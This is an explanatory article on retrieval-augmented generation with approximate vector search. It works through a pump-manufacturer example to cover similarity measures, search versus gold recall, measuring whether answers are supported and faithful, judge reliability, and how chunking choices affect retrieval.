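# Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Approximate Indexes and Whether Answers Are Supported

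## From question to retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a document collection before it answers a question. Many current systems pick the passages by vector search. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and turns the question into a list of the same length, and the system fetches the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. RAG lets a language model use private or recent documents that were not in its training data, and it gives readers passages to check the answer against.

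Comparing the question with every stored vector takes too long in a large collection, so engineers usually use an approximate search, which checks only part of the data and sometimes misses a close match. The effect on the answers is hard to predict. The language model may not have needed the missed match, and even an exact search may return ten close matches that don't contain the answer, perhaps because the relevant paragraph was split in the middle or because the embedding model placed the right text far from the question. *The Faiss Library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) similarly attributes a system's accuracy partly to how well distance reflects the match the user wants and partly to how well the search finds the nearest vectors.

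### One question, step by step

Suppose a pump manufacturer keeps 1 million documents (manuals, contracts, service notes) of 3,000 tokens each. A token is the unit of text that language models process, about three quarters of an English word.

Most of the work happens before a user asks a question. A program cuts every document into ten chunks of 300 tokens, which makes 10 million chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, here a vector of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. At four bytes per number, one embedding takes 4,096 bytes and the whole set takes about 41 GB. The program loads the embeddings into an index, the data structure that determines which embeddings a search examines, and keeps a pointer from each embedding to its text.

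A technician then types, "How long is the warranty on the P-40 pump?" The embedding model turns the question into 1,024 numbers as well. The index returns the k chunks whose embeddings are nearest to the question's, say with k = 10. Once retrieved, the chunks are usually called passages. The system puts the text of the ten passages, about 3,000 tokens, into a prompt with an instruction and the question. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) puts the instruction first, then the passages, then the question. The generator, a language model, writes the answer. It receives only the prompt, not the embeddings or the other 9,999,990 chunks.

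Real systems add to this process. *RAG-Stack* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists steps that rewrite the question or reorder the passages, as well as "agentic" pipelines, in which a language model decides at run time when to search and whether to search again. When these pipelines use vector search, each search still embeds a query and fetches its neighbours.

### Where the method came from

Until 2020, question-answering systems mostly found passages by keyword, typically with BM25, a formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing, such as "bad guy" and "villain". Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained two neural encoders, one for questions and one for passages, to give a question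 and its answering passage similar vectors. A network that reads the question and passage together can judge a pair better, but it would have to run once per passage for every question. Separate encoders let the team embed all of Wikipedia, 21 million passages of 100 words, in advance. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages retrieved with these encoders included one with the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD (68.8% against 63.2%), where annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

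A month later Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined this retriever to a text generator and gave the combination its name. Their generator read the question with one passage at a time, and the system weighted the resulting word probabilities by retrieval score. The pump example uses a simpler arrangement, with all k passages in a single prompt. They also showed that replacing the index changes the system's answers. They asked who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system named the 2016 holder 70% of the time when it searched a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, but 12% of the time when it searched a 2018 copy. Both teams searched with Faiss, an open-source library released alongside a paper by Johnson, Douze and Jégou (2017), *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs*. Lewis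 and colleagues chose one of its approximate indexes, so approximate search has been part of RAG since the paper that named it. Their index for Wikipedia took about 100 GB of memory.

### Three measures of closeness

"Nearest" needs a measure. Write q for the question's vector and x for a chunk's, and ‖x‖ for the length of x. Three measures are common:

- **Euclidean distance**, ‖q − x‖ = √Σ(qᵢ − xᵢ)², is the straight-line distance between the two points. Smaller means closer.
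- **Inner product**, q·x = Σqᵢxᵢ, multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up. Larger means closer.
- **Cosine**, q·x / (‖q‖‖x‖), is the inner product with both lengths divided out, so that only the angle counts. Larger means closer.

For computing distances, Johnson and colleagues use the expansion

‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 q·x.

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are 1 each and the inner product is the cosine, which leaves

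‖q − x‖² = 2 − 2 cos(q, x).

A cosine of 0.9 thus means a squared distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.8 means 0.4. Whenever the cosine falls the distance rises, so all three measures put the chunks in the same order. (Strictly, only the stored vectors need length 1. The question's own length is the same in every comparison and cannot change the order.)

Without that normalization the measures can disagree completely. Take q = (1, 0) and three stored vectors:

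| Stored vector | Euclidean distance | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B = (4, 4) | 5 | 4 | 0.71 |
| C = (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |

C has the smallest distance to the query, B the largest inner product and A the highest cosine similarity. Dividing each vector by its length moves A to (1, 0), B to (0.71, 0.71) and C to (0.89, 0.45), and all three measures then rank them A, C, B.

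According to *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, 2026), the cosine of normalized vectors is the standard set-up for dense text retrieval. However, Karpukhin and colleagues found that inner product and Euclidean distance worked about equally well for their encoders, and both better than cosine, presumably because the lengths of their vectors held some information. The index needs to use the measure the embedding model was trained with. Otherwise, both exact and approximate search return the wrong neighbours without raising an error.

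An index that supports only Euclidean distance can still be used with a model that needs the inner product. Douze and colleagues do this by choosing a number α at least as large as the length of the longest stored vector, then appending √(α² − ‖x‖²) to each stored vector x and 0 to the question's vector. Every stored vector then has length α and the inner products are unchanged, so by the expansion above, ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by inner product. The extra coordinate behaves differently from the others, which can make the vectors harder to index.

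### What exact search costs

Exact search compares the question with every stored vector. In the pump archive that is 10 million comparisons of 1,024 multiplications each, or roughly 10 billion multiplications per question. The heavier burden is reading the data, since every vector has to travel from memory to the processor:

10,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes = 40.96 GB.

At an illustrative 100 GB a second, a machine takes 0.4 seconds to read 40 GB of vectors, so it can process two or three questions a second. Johnson and colleagues increase this rate by batching questions into one matrix multiplication, so that many questions can share a pass over the vectors. But each user still waits for the pass to finish, and the pass takes longer in proportion to the size of the archive. Leto and colleagues put the embeddings of a corpus like Wikipedia at about 170 GB.

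Some search methods can skip most of the vectors and still guarantee the right result when the vectors have few dimensions. With many dimensions, Douze and colleagues report, these methods are no faster than going through every vector. Faster search therefore requires giving up the guarantee, as approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search does. It either sorts the vectors into clusters or links them into a graph beforehand so that it can examine only some of them, or it works on compressed copies. Douze and colleagues say that skipping vectors becomes essential to fast search at around 10,000 vectors, a thousandth of the number in the pump archive.

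The gain in speed can be very large. With a graph index over their 21 million passages, Karpukhin and colleagues processed 995 queries a second on one server, retrieving 100 passages for each. Computing the embeddings beforehand took 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and building the index took another 8.5 hours, while a keyword index took about half an hour to build.

### Two kinds of recall

An approximate search can miss some of the nearest neighbours, and the usual measure of this loss is search recall, the share of the k exact nearest neighbours that the search returns. If N is the exact set and Ñ the approximate one, search recall is |N ∩ Ñ| / k. Computing it requires an exact search for comparison but no human judgement, which is much of its appeal. Gold recall requires annotators to mark the passages that contain the evidence for the right answer, called gold passages. It is the share of these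 gold passages that appear among the k retrieved.

Search recall and gold recall can differ in either direction. Suppose the warranty question has one gold passage, which exact search ranks fourth of the 10 million. With k = 10, an approximate search that finds nine of the ten true neighbours but misses the fourth has a search recall of 0.9 and a gold recall of 0. A less accurate search that finds only six, including the fourth, has a search recall of 0.6 and a gold recall of 1. If the gold passage ranks eleventh instead, exact search misses it, even though its search recall is 1 by definition. An approximate search that returns the eleventh passage in place of a true neighbour finds the gold passage by luck.

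Gold passages often rank outside the top ten. Leto and colleagues ran exact search with BGE-base, a widely used embedding model at the time, and at k = 10 retrieved 38.7% of the gold passages for ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and 27.8% for Natural Questions. Exact search already returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so a better index could not have recovered the rest. Low gold recall alone therefore doesn't show that the index is at fault.

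Published "recall@k" figures need careful reading because the term may mean either of these. Douze and colleagues note that even within vector search, some papers use it for the chance that the single nearest neighbour is among the k results. The 78.4% reported by Karpukhin and colleagues is a different measure, the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contains the answer. Dimitropoulos points out that search recall counts only matching identifiers, so a missed neighbour lowers recall by the same amount whether its replacement is almost as close or much farther away.

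### Support, faithfulness and correctness

Once the passages are in the prompt, the quality of the result depends on three separate properties: support, faithfulness and correctness. The passages provide support if they contain enough information to establish the correct answer. The generated answer is faithful if every claim in it follows from the passages the generator received, whether or not the claim is true. It is correct if it agrees with a reference answer, whatever the generator based it on.

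Suppose the P-40 warranty is 36 months under the current terms, and that an old datasheet in the archive still gives 24. Four answers to the technician's question are then possible:

| Passages retrieved | Answer | Support | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current terms | "36 months" | yes | yes | yes |
| Current terms | "24 months" | yes | no | no |
| Old datasheet only | "24 months" | no | yes | no |
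| Old datasheet only | "36 months" | no | no | yes |

The two wrong answers have the same wording but need different fixes. When the prompt contains the current terms, the error is in the generator, and changing the search won't help. When the prompt contains only the datasheet, the generator worked as intended and the retrieval failed, though the table doesn't show whether the cause was the chunking, the embedding model, the index or a small k.

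The last row is the most misleading case, because the generator may have learned the figure from its training data, and a test that scores only correctness will count the answer as a success. Models often answer correctly without sufficient passages. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found rates of 35–62% for leading models of that year when the passages did not suffice. The effect remained after they removed questions that a model could answer without any passages, so memory does not explain all of it, and incomplete passages can still hold useful hints.

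A longer answer can combine the expected figure with an unsupported claim, as "36 months, including the seals" does if no passage mentions seals. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, explicitly warns of this combination. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, treats omissions and refusals as unhelpful but not unfaithful, because they contain nothing invented. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) even counts a model as more faithful if it declines to answer when the passages are irrelevant.

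Two related definitions are easy to confuse with these. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it yields a plausible answer, true or not, because they want a label that works at run time, when no reference answer is available. The old datasheet is sufficient by that test, although it does not support the correct answer. "Faithful" also has a second sense. *Ragas* (2023), a method for scoring RAG systems automatically, uses it as above, for answers whose claims can be inferred from the passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, reserve it for citations of documents that the model actually used. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and only then finds a supporting passage to cite, the answer is faithful in the first sense but the citation is not faithful in the second. In their experiment,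 up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this second sense.

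## Measuring whether retrieved text supports the answer

To test whether a faster index or a different chunk size makes the pump manufacturer's system lose any supported answers, an engineer needs questions with known answers, a record of where the evidence is, and a scoring method. All three should be in place before tuning starts, because anyone who picks the questions after seeing results can easily end up with ones that favor the new setting.

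### Choosing the questions

Questions from real users are best, and search logs are the obvious source. Questions that annotators write from the passages favour keyword search, as SQuAD's did. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used questions taken from Bing's search logs shortly before the test, to make them less likely to appear in training data. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, and the US standards institute NIST supplies the human assessors.

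The test should include some questions that the archive can't answer, such as one about the warranty on a pump the company never made. The generator should abstain on these, and a test without them rewards a generator that always guesses. Someone has to check that the answers are missing from the archive. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told four small models to reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient, and the models did so for 15% to 52% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Testers can't tell from such a rate whether the abstentions were warranted unless they know which questions were unanswerable.

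The set also needs questions that draw on several passages, such as "Which pumps have a longer warranty than the P-40?" Results on these questions depend more on the index. If an approximate search returns each needed passage 90% of the time, independently of the others, it returns all the passages for a question that needs four only 66% of the time. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, chose such questions for their benchmark, ALCE. One of ALCE's three datasets, QAMPARI, asks for lists whose items come from different passages. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, used 105 requests of several sentences each and split every request into sub-questions, so that a score could reflect how many sub-questions an answer covered.

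### Marking the gold passages

Marking evidence as a span of the original document is safer than marking it as a chunk, because chunk boundaries move whenever the chunking changes. Annotators should also look for evidence beyond what the current system retrieves, or the test can't show what the system misses. If two passages state the same fact, the record should list them as alternatives. Otherwise, a search that finds only one of them gets a gold recall of 0.5, even though that passage fully supports the answer.

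Language models can do some of this marking, though not very reliably. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In TREC 2025, NIST assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many sub-questions they covered. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best automatic grader gave the same grade only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Agreement was higher in *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, at 0.32 to 0.53 between models and people, but people agreed with each other at 0.55 to 0.73. Automatic grades did rank whole retrieval systems in nearly the same order as human grades in TREC 2025. They may therefore be good enough for choosing between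 two very different systems, but not for deciding whether one particular question lost its evidence.

### How many questions are enough

A score measured on one sample of questions would probably differ on another, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. Leto and colleagues drew as many questions as the dataset held, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They computed the mean score, repeated this 1,000 times, and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% confidence interval. With 948 ASQA questions and ten passages each, the generator's answers contained 38.7% of the expected short answers (95% interval 36.6% to 41.0%). The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so 200 questions would give roughly ±5 percentage points instead of ±2.

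Two indexes often differ by less than the margin of error on either score, but comparing them on the same questions measures the difference more precisely. Suppose 300 questions go through both indexes and about 70% of the answers are supported. The faster index loses support on nine questions and gains it on three, a net loss of 2 percentage points. The interval around each index's own score is about ±5 points. Resampling the per-question differences gives a narrower interval, about −4.3 to +0.3 points. This interval includes zero, so the faster index may be no worse, but a loss much larger than 4 points is unlikely.

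Resampling should be done by question rather than by claim. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, one question produced up to seven claims from the same passages and answer, so the claims tended to succeed or fail together. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) warns that its own significance tests treat claims as independent and therefore overstate their precision.

### Scoring claim by claim

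Suppose the system answers, "The P-40 warranty lasts 36 months and covers the seals." Scoring takes three steps.

The first step is to split the answer into claims. ALCE mostly splits by sentence, but the example sentence makes two claims, and a passage might support only one. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes ALiiCE, a method that uses grammatical structure to split sentences into single claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the second claim in the example becomes "The P-40 warranty covers the seals."

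Next, a model tests each claim against the passages. An entailment model is a classifier that reads a premise (the passages) and a hypothesis (the claim) and predicts whether the premise establishes the hypothesis. A language-model judge makes the same prediction by following written instructions. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between full, partial and no support, and had the impression that it judged better when it saw one passage at a time. But a claim that combines two passages would fail that test, so it is worth checking failed claims again with all the passages together.

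The last step is to average. If the passages give the 36 months but don't mention seals, the answer scores 0.5.

This score measures faithfulness, because the claims come from the generated answer. To measure support, the same procedure has to run on the claims of the reference answer. If the search returns only the old datasheet, the generated "24 months" scores 1 and the reference "36 months" scores 0. (Where no reference answer exists, the sufficiency label of Joren and colleagues is a substitute.)

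Averaging over claims gives an answer with nine supported claims out of ten a score of 0.9, even if the unsupported claim is the one that matters, such as the length of a warranty. It therefore helps to report the share of fully supported answers too. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a Google benchmark, accepts a response only if the document supports all of it. It first disqualifies responses that don't do what the user asked, because an evasive answer makes few claims that could be unsupported. However, this stricter score is more sensitive to judging errors. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the most accurate judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences. If a judge mislabels 10% of sentences and its errors are independent, it would label every sentence in a ten-sentence answer correctly only about 35% of the time.

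### Citation recall and citation precision

If the generator cites its passages, a tester can also check whether each citation supports the sentence it is attached to. ALCE measures this in two ways, both using an entailment model φ, where φ(p, s) = 1 if text p establishes statement s and 0 otherwise.

A statement's **citation recall** is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it. The answer's score is the average over its statements.

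**Citation precision** is the average score of an answer's citations. A citation c scores 1 if its statement s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support s on its own, φ(c, s) = 0, and the remaining citations still support s.

Take an answer with three sentences and four citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
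| The P-40 warranty lasts 36 months. | [1] current terms, which give the period; [2] a page of P-40 dimensions | 1 | [1]: 1, [2]: 0 |
| It starts on the day of delivery. | [3] current terms, which give the start date | 1 | [3]: 1 |
| It covers the seals. | [4] instructions for replacing seals | 0 | [4]: 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/4, or 0.5. If [1] gives 36 months for "all standard pumps" and [2] lists the P-40 as a standard pump, the claim needs both passages for support, so both citations count and precision rises to 0.75.

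To save labour, the TREC assessors check only the first passage that each sentence cites. They give 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In the original version of the example, this method gives 0.67 for both precision and recall, and the assessors miss the useless page of dimensions.

A system can earn high citation scores with a poor answer. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top passage and citing it scored almost perfectly on these measures. In the human scoring for TREC 2025, the run with the best-supported sentences (0.84) covered only 6% of the essential facts, while the run that covered the most (39%) scored 0.36 for support. Optimizing for an automatic score also inflates it. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, that score rose by 8.6 points on ASQA, but the human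 score rose by only 4.6.

Citation recall can be low even when the evidence was retrieved. When Leto and colleagues raised k from 5 to 100 on ASQA, gold recall rose from 28% to 69% while citation recall fell from 62% to 26%. More of the evidence was in the prompt, but the generator's citations supported its statements less often.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

How often model judges agree with people depends heavily on the material. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where the judge compared clinical claims with verbatim quotations, agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.86 between each pair among the judge and two annotators on 70 examples. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges matched two annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), GPT-5 Mini reached a precision and a recall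 of about 0.81 on 1,000 pairs of sentences and cited documents. For the TREC 2024 answers, GPT-4o and the NIST assessors gave the same grade, out of three possible, in only 56% of 6,742 cases. Agreement was 72% on another set of topics where the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, but some of them may have deferred to it.

Automatic judges also tend to be more lenient than people. GPT-4o graded 1,211 of those 6,742 pairs as "no support", while the assessors graded 2,338 that way. A year later, GPT-OSS 120B scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did, in one case 0.68 against 0.41. In both years, the automatic judge and the assessors ranked the systems in a similar order. An automatic judge is therefore more useful for ranking systems than for estimating what share of a system's sentences is supported.

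Some disagreements come from errors in the human labels. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge a sample of the cases where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. When the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's grade, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. The sample contained only disagreements, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is more accurate overall. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that rechecking the human labels for summaries raised the measured accuracy of two models by 2% to 9%. But careful annotators can be very consistent. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts' faithfulness scores on 50 answers correlated at 0.96, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at around 0.8.

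High raw agreement may mean little when nearly every claim is supported. Suppose a judge and a person each flag five of 100 claims as unsupported, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the claims, yet kappa is −0.05, and the judge has missed every problem the person found. *ragR* (2026) reports this pattern, with 90% to 93% agreement on faithfulness and kappas from −0.01 to 0.30.

Entailment models are much cheaper to run than language-model judges, but one that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, measured how well eight automatic scorers separate supported from unsupported claims. They used AUROC, the chance that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual answers and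 0.53 on a set of long ones. Two language models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people, so a second model can't replace human labels.

The remedy is to validate the scorer on the archive's own claims. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* set minimum thresholds in advance of 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40 on 100 claims labelled by two outsiders. The sample should include plenty of unsupported claims, because the test is meant to find them. Changing the judge requires a new check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, kept the earlier benchmark's prompts but updated its judges and compared candidates on 320 private examples.

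### What simpler scores miss

Exact match checks whether the expected short answer appears in the output, regardless of whether it came from the retrieved passages. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the ASQA questions with five passages and again with none. Without the passages, the share of expected answers it produced fell only slightly, from 40.4% to 38.3%. Citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%, even though a separate search had attached the best-matching passage to each sentence of the answers written without passages.

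BERTScore compares two texts by matching each token in one to the token in the other with the most similar embedding, then averaging the similarities. "The warranty lasts 24 months" and "The warranty lasts 36 months" differ only in the number, so they score as nearly identical. In the study by Ding and colleagues, BERTScore as a test of support reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one set of long answers but only 0.60 on short claims with small edits, where entailment-trained models reached 0.81 to 0.89.

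A judge's score out of ten usually mixes support with relevance, completeness and style. If the retrieved text no longer supports an answer's key figure but the answer is still fluent and on topic, the score might drop only from 9 to 8, which is hard to tell from noise. Average scores can also match when individual scores don't. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), about an assistant for university policies, GPT-5.4 rated how well passages supported the answers on a scale from 0 to 2. Its mean rating was 1.67 and the human mean was 1.63, but kappa, which measures agreement on individual ratings beyond chance, was only 0.40.

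### Citations that fit but that the model did not use

All these scores only compare texts, so they can't show how the model arrived at its answer. This means they can't detect what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, where a model answers from its training and finds a citation afterwards. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the passage was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it.

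A cited passage's influence on an answer is hard to observe directly, so one experiment tested a consequence of it, that adding irrelevant text should not move a citation. Command R+, a model built for RAG, first answered questions with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited, appended it to a different passage, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else.

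These rates don't account for how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan measured that baseline by running the same context without the planted words, then subtracted it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, planting four words in an uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims on four datasets. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for who played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

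The baseline matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. The test selects passages that the model has already cited, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 100% without the planted words. With them it is 79% to 90%, so this high raw rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. When only citations for the claim in question count, the effect is 11 to 20 percentage points.

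The two studies differ in model, prompt and scoring, so the gap between 57% and 14% has no clear explanation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

A second test from Wallat and colleagues' definition is to change the fact in the text, for example from 36 months to 30 in the current terms. If the model still answers 36, it either took the figure from another passage or had learned it in training. A worse index will hardly affect correctness on questions the model can answer without retrieval, so a test set full of them would make any index look good enough.

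## Cutting documents into chunks

Once the test questions are ready, the first setting to try is how the program cuts documents into chunks. An embedding model accepts only a limited length of text, and a single vector for a whole manual would have to represent installation, maintenance and warranty together. But very short chunks may leave out the words that make a fact understandable.

### What a cut can separate

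Suppose the pump archive contains this paragraph:

> The warranty terms for the P-40 changed on 1 March 2024. Pumps sold before that date have a warranty of 24 months. For later sales it is 36 months.

If a chunk ends after the first sentence, the next chunk holds both warranty periods but neither the name of the pump nor the date. Without "P-40" in the text, the chunk's vector may be no closer to the technician's question than the vectors of warranty chunks about other pumps. If the search returns the chunk anyway, the generator can't use it to identify the pump or the date, so the passage doesn't support "36 months".

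In *Late Chunking*, Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024) measured the first kind of damage on an invented financial report split into one-sentence chunks. The query asked for ACME Corp's revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023. The sentence with the answer begins "It highlighted a 3% revenue growth" and doesn't name the company. Its cosine similarity with the query was only 0.63, while the opening sentence, which names ACME and the quarter but gives no figure, scored 0.85. In a large archive, many irrelevant chunks could fall between those two scores.

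Small chunks more often separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. In *Adaptive Chunking*, de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026) counted these breaks in a collection of legal, technical and social-science documents. When they cut after every five sentences (146 tokens on average), the pronoun and the name were separated in about 14% of cases. With chunks of up to 1,100 tokens that followed the document's structure, the figure was 1%.

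### How the methods work

The simplest method counts tokens. With a chunk size S and an overlap O, the first chunk covers tokens 1 to S, and each later chunk starts S − O tokens after the start of the previous one. This is very fast, but it can cut a sentence in half. A sentence-preserving chunker avoids that by adding whole sentences until the next one would exceed the limit. It could still make the bad cut in the warranty paragraph, because that cut falls between two sentences.

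Structure-aware methods look for headings, paragraphs and tables. De Moura Júnior and colleagues built one that works in two passes. The first pass splits the text at titles, then divides any piece that is still over the length limit, first at section breaks, then at sentences and finally at characters. The second pass joins neighbouring pieces as long as the result stays within the limit. Their pipeline also keeps headings with the text below them and repeats the header row when it divides a large table. Such a chunker would usually keep the warranty paragraph in one piece.

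Semantic chunking groups sentences by meaning. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) uses a version in which a small model embeds every sentence, and the program merges adjacent sentences if their cosine exceeds 0.5 and the chunk has room. If the three warranty sentences have cosines of 0.7 and 0.6 with their neighbours, they stay together. If the next sentence, about delivery, scores 0.3, it starts a new chunk. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the threshold relative to the other similarities in the document. It also tests two methods that use a large language model. LumberChunker has the model mark topic shifts between paragraphs, and proposition chunking has it rewrite the text as separate facts.

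Late chunking, the method that Günther and colleagues introduced, leaves the boundaries alone and changes the embedding. Many embedding models first compute a vector for every token, taking the surrounding text into account, and then average these vectors. Normally each chunk goes through the model separately. In late chunking the whole document goes through once, which gives token vectors θ₁ to θₘ, and the program then averages over the tokens of each chunk. For a chunk that runs from token a to token b, the embedding is

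e = (θₐ + … + θ_b) / (b − a + 1).

The vectors for "that date" can now carry some information from "1 March 2024", even though the date is in another chunk. In the ACME example, late chunking raised the cosine of the answering sentence from 0.63 to 0.85, slightly above that of the opening sentence. The document has to fit into the embedding model's input, which was 8,192 tokens for the model in that test. The pump documents would fit, and Günther and colleagues divide longer documents into large overlapping sections.

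Adding a written context note to each chunk has a similar effect. A language model reads the document and one of its chunks and writes a short explanation, such as "From the P-40 warranty terms, which changed on 1 March 2024." The program puts this note in front of the chunk and embeds the two together. With the note added, the answering sentence about ACME scored 0.86. A version that takes less computation adds only the document's title.

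Late chunking changes only the vector, so the generator still receives "that date" with nothing to show which date is meant. A note can help with both retrieval and generation, provided the system also puts it in the prompt.

### Answers lost before any search

Cutting a document into chunks can lose answers before the search begins. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with 500 questions from SQuAD and a collection of 20,958 short source texts, mostly single paragraphs. Muthyam split each text into non-overlapping chunks and checked whether each answer was still recoverable. At 80 tokens per chunk, 23 of the 500 answers were lost. The losses fell to 14 at 100 tokens, 9 at 120 and 3 at 140.

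A filter explains much of this pattern. The program deleted any chunk shorter than about 20 tokens, and cutting a text into equal windows usually leaves a shorter chunk at the end. With 80-token chunks, a 170-token text splits into 80, 80 and 10 tokens, and the filter deletes the last 10 along with any answer in them. Using 140-token chunks splits the same text into 140 and 30 tokens, both long enough to keep. Muthyam also attributes some losses to boundaries that separate an answer from the context it needs, but does not give separate counts for the two causes.

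No index could have recovered those 23 answers, because the filter removed them before the text reached the embedding model. The rest of the system could therefore achieve at most 95.4%. The pump documents would probably lose less to the same filter, because each has 3,000 tokens and at most one short remainder, whereas the SQuAD texts are so short that a remainder is a large part of each one.

Short chunks are worth filtering because a fragment that ranks among the top k takes the place of a useful passage. De Moura Júnior and colleagues found that several unfiltered methods produced fragments of four tokens or fewer in their collection. They merged chunks of under 100 tokens with a neighbour, which removes the fragments without losing the text.

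### What overlap costs and whether it helps

Overlap is a common remedy for bad cuts. If every chunk repeats the last 60 tokens of the one before, a fact and its context are more likely to appear together in at least one chunk.

With an overlap of share r, each chunk adds only 1 − r of its length in new text, so the number of chunks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 1.25 for a 20% overlap. In the pump archive, a new 300-token chunk would start every 240 tokens, and the index would grow from 10 million to 12.5 million vectors, or from 41 GB to 51 GB. The true figure is a little higher because the last chunk of a document is rarely full. A 3,000-token document needs (3,000 − 60)/240 = 12.25 chunks, which rounds up to 13. The index would then hold 13 million vectors and take up 53 GB, and an exact search would take 30% longer to read them than without overlap.

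Bennani and Moslonka tested whether this improves answers. They used questions from Natural Questions and cut English Wikipedia into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, in steps of 50, with an overlap of 0 or 20%. They compared token windows, sentence-preserving chunks, semantic merging and a splitter meant for source code. For each question, the system added the top-ranked chunks to the prompt until it reached a budget of between 500 and 10,000 tokens. A small language model, Ministral-8B, then answered from these chunks or replied "NONE".

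Overlap made no measurable difference, changing the exact-match score by at most 0.001 and BERTScore by at most 0.004, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Bennani and Moslonka suggest that overlap mostly added near-duplicates.

However, they retrieved passages with SPLADE, a sparse method, rather than the dense embeddings of the pump example. SPLADE gives each text weights for individual words, including related words that don't appear in it, and matches texts by the words they share. A dense embedding represents the whole chunk as one vector, so a bad cut could affect it differently.

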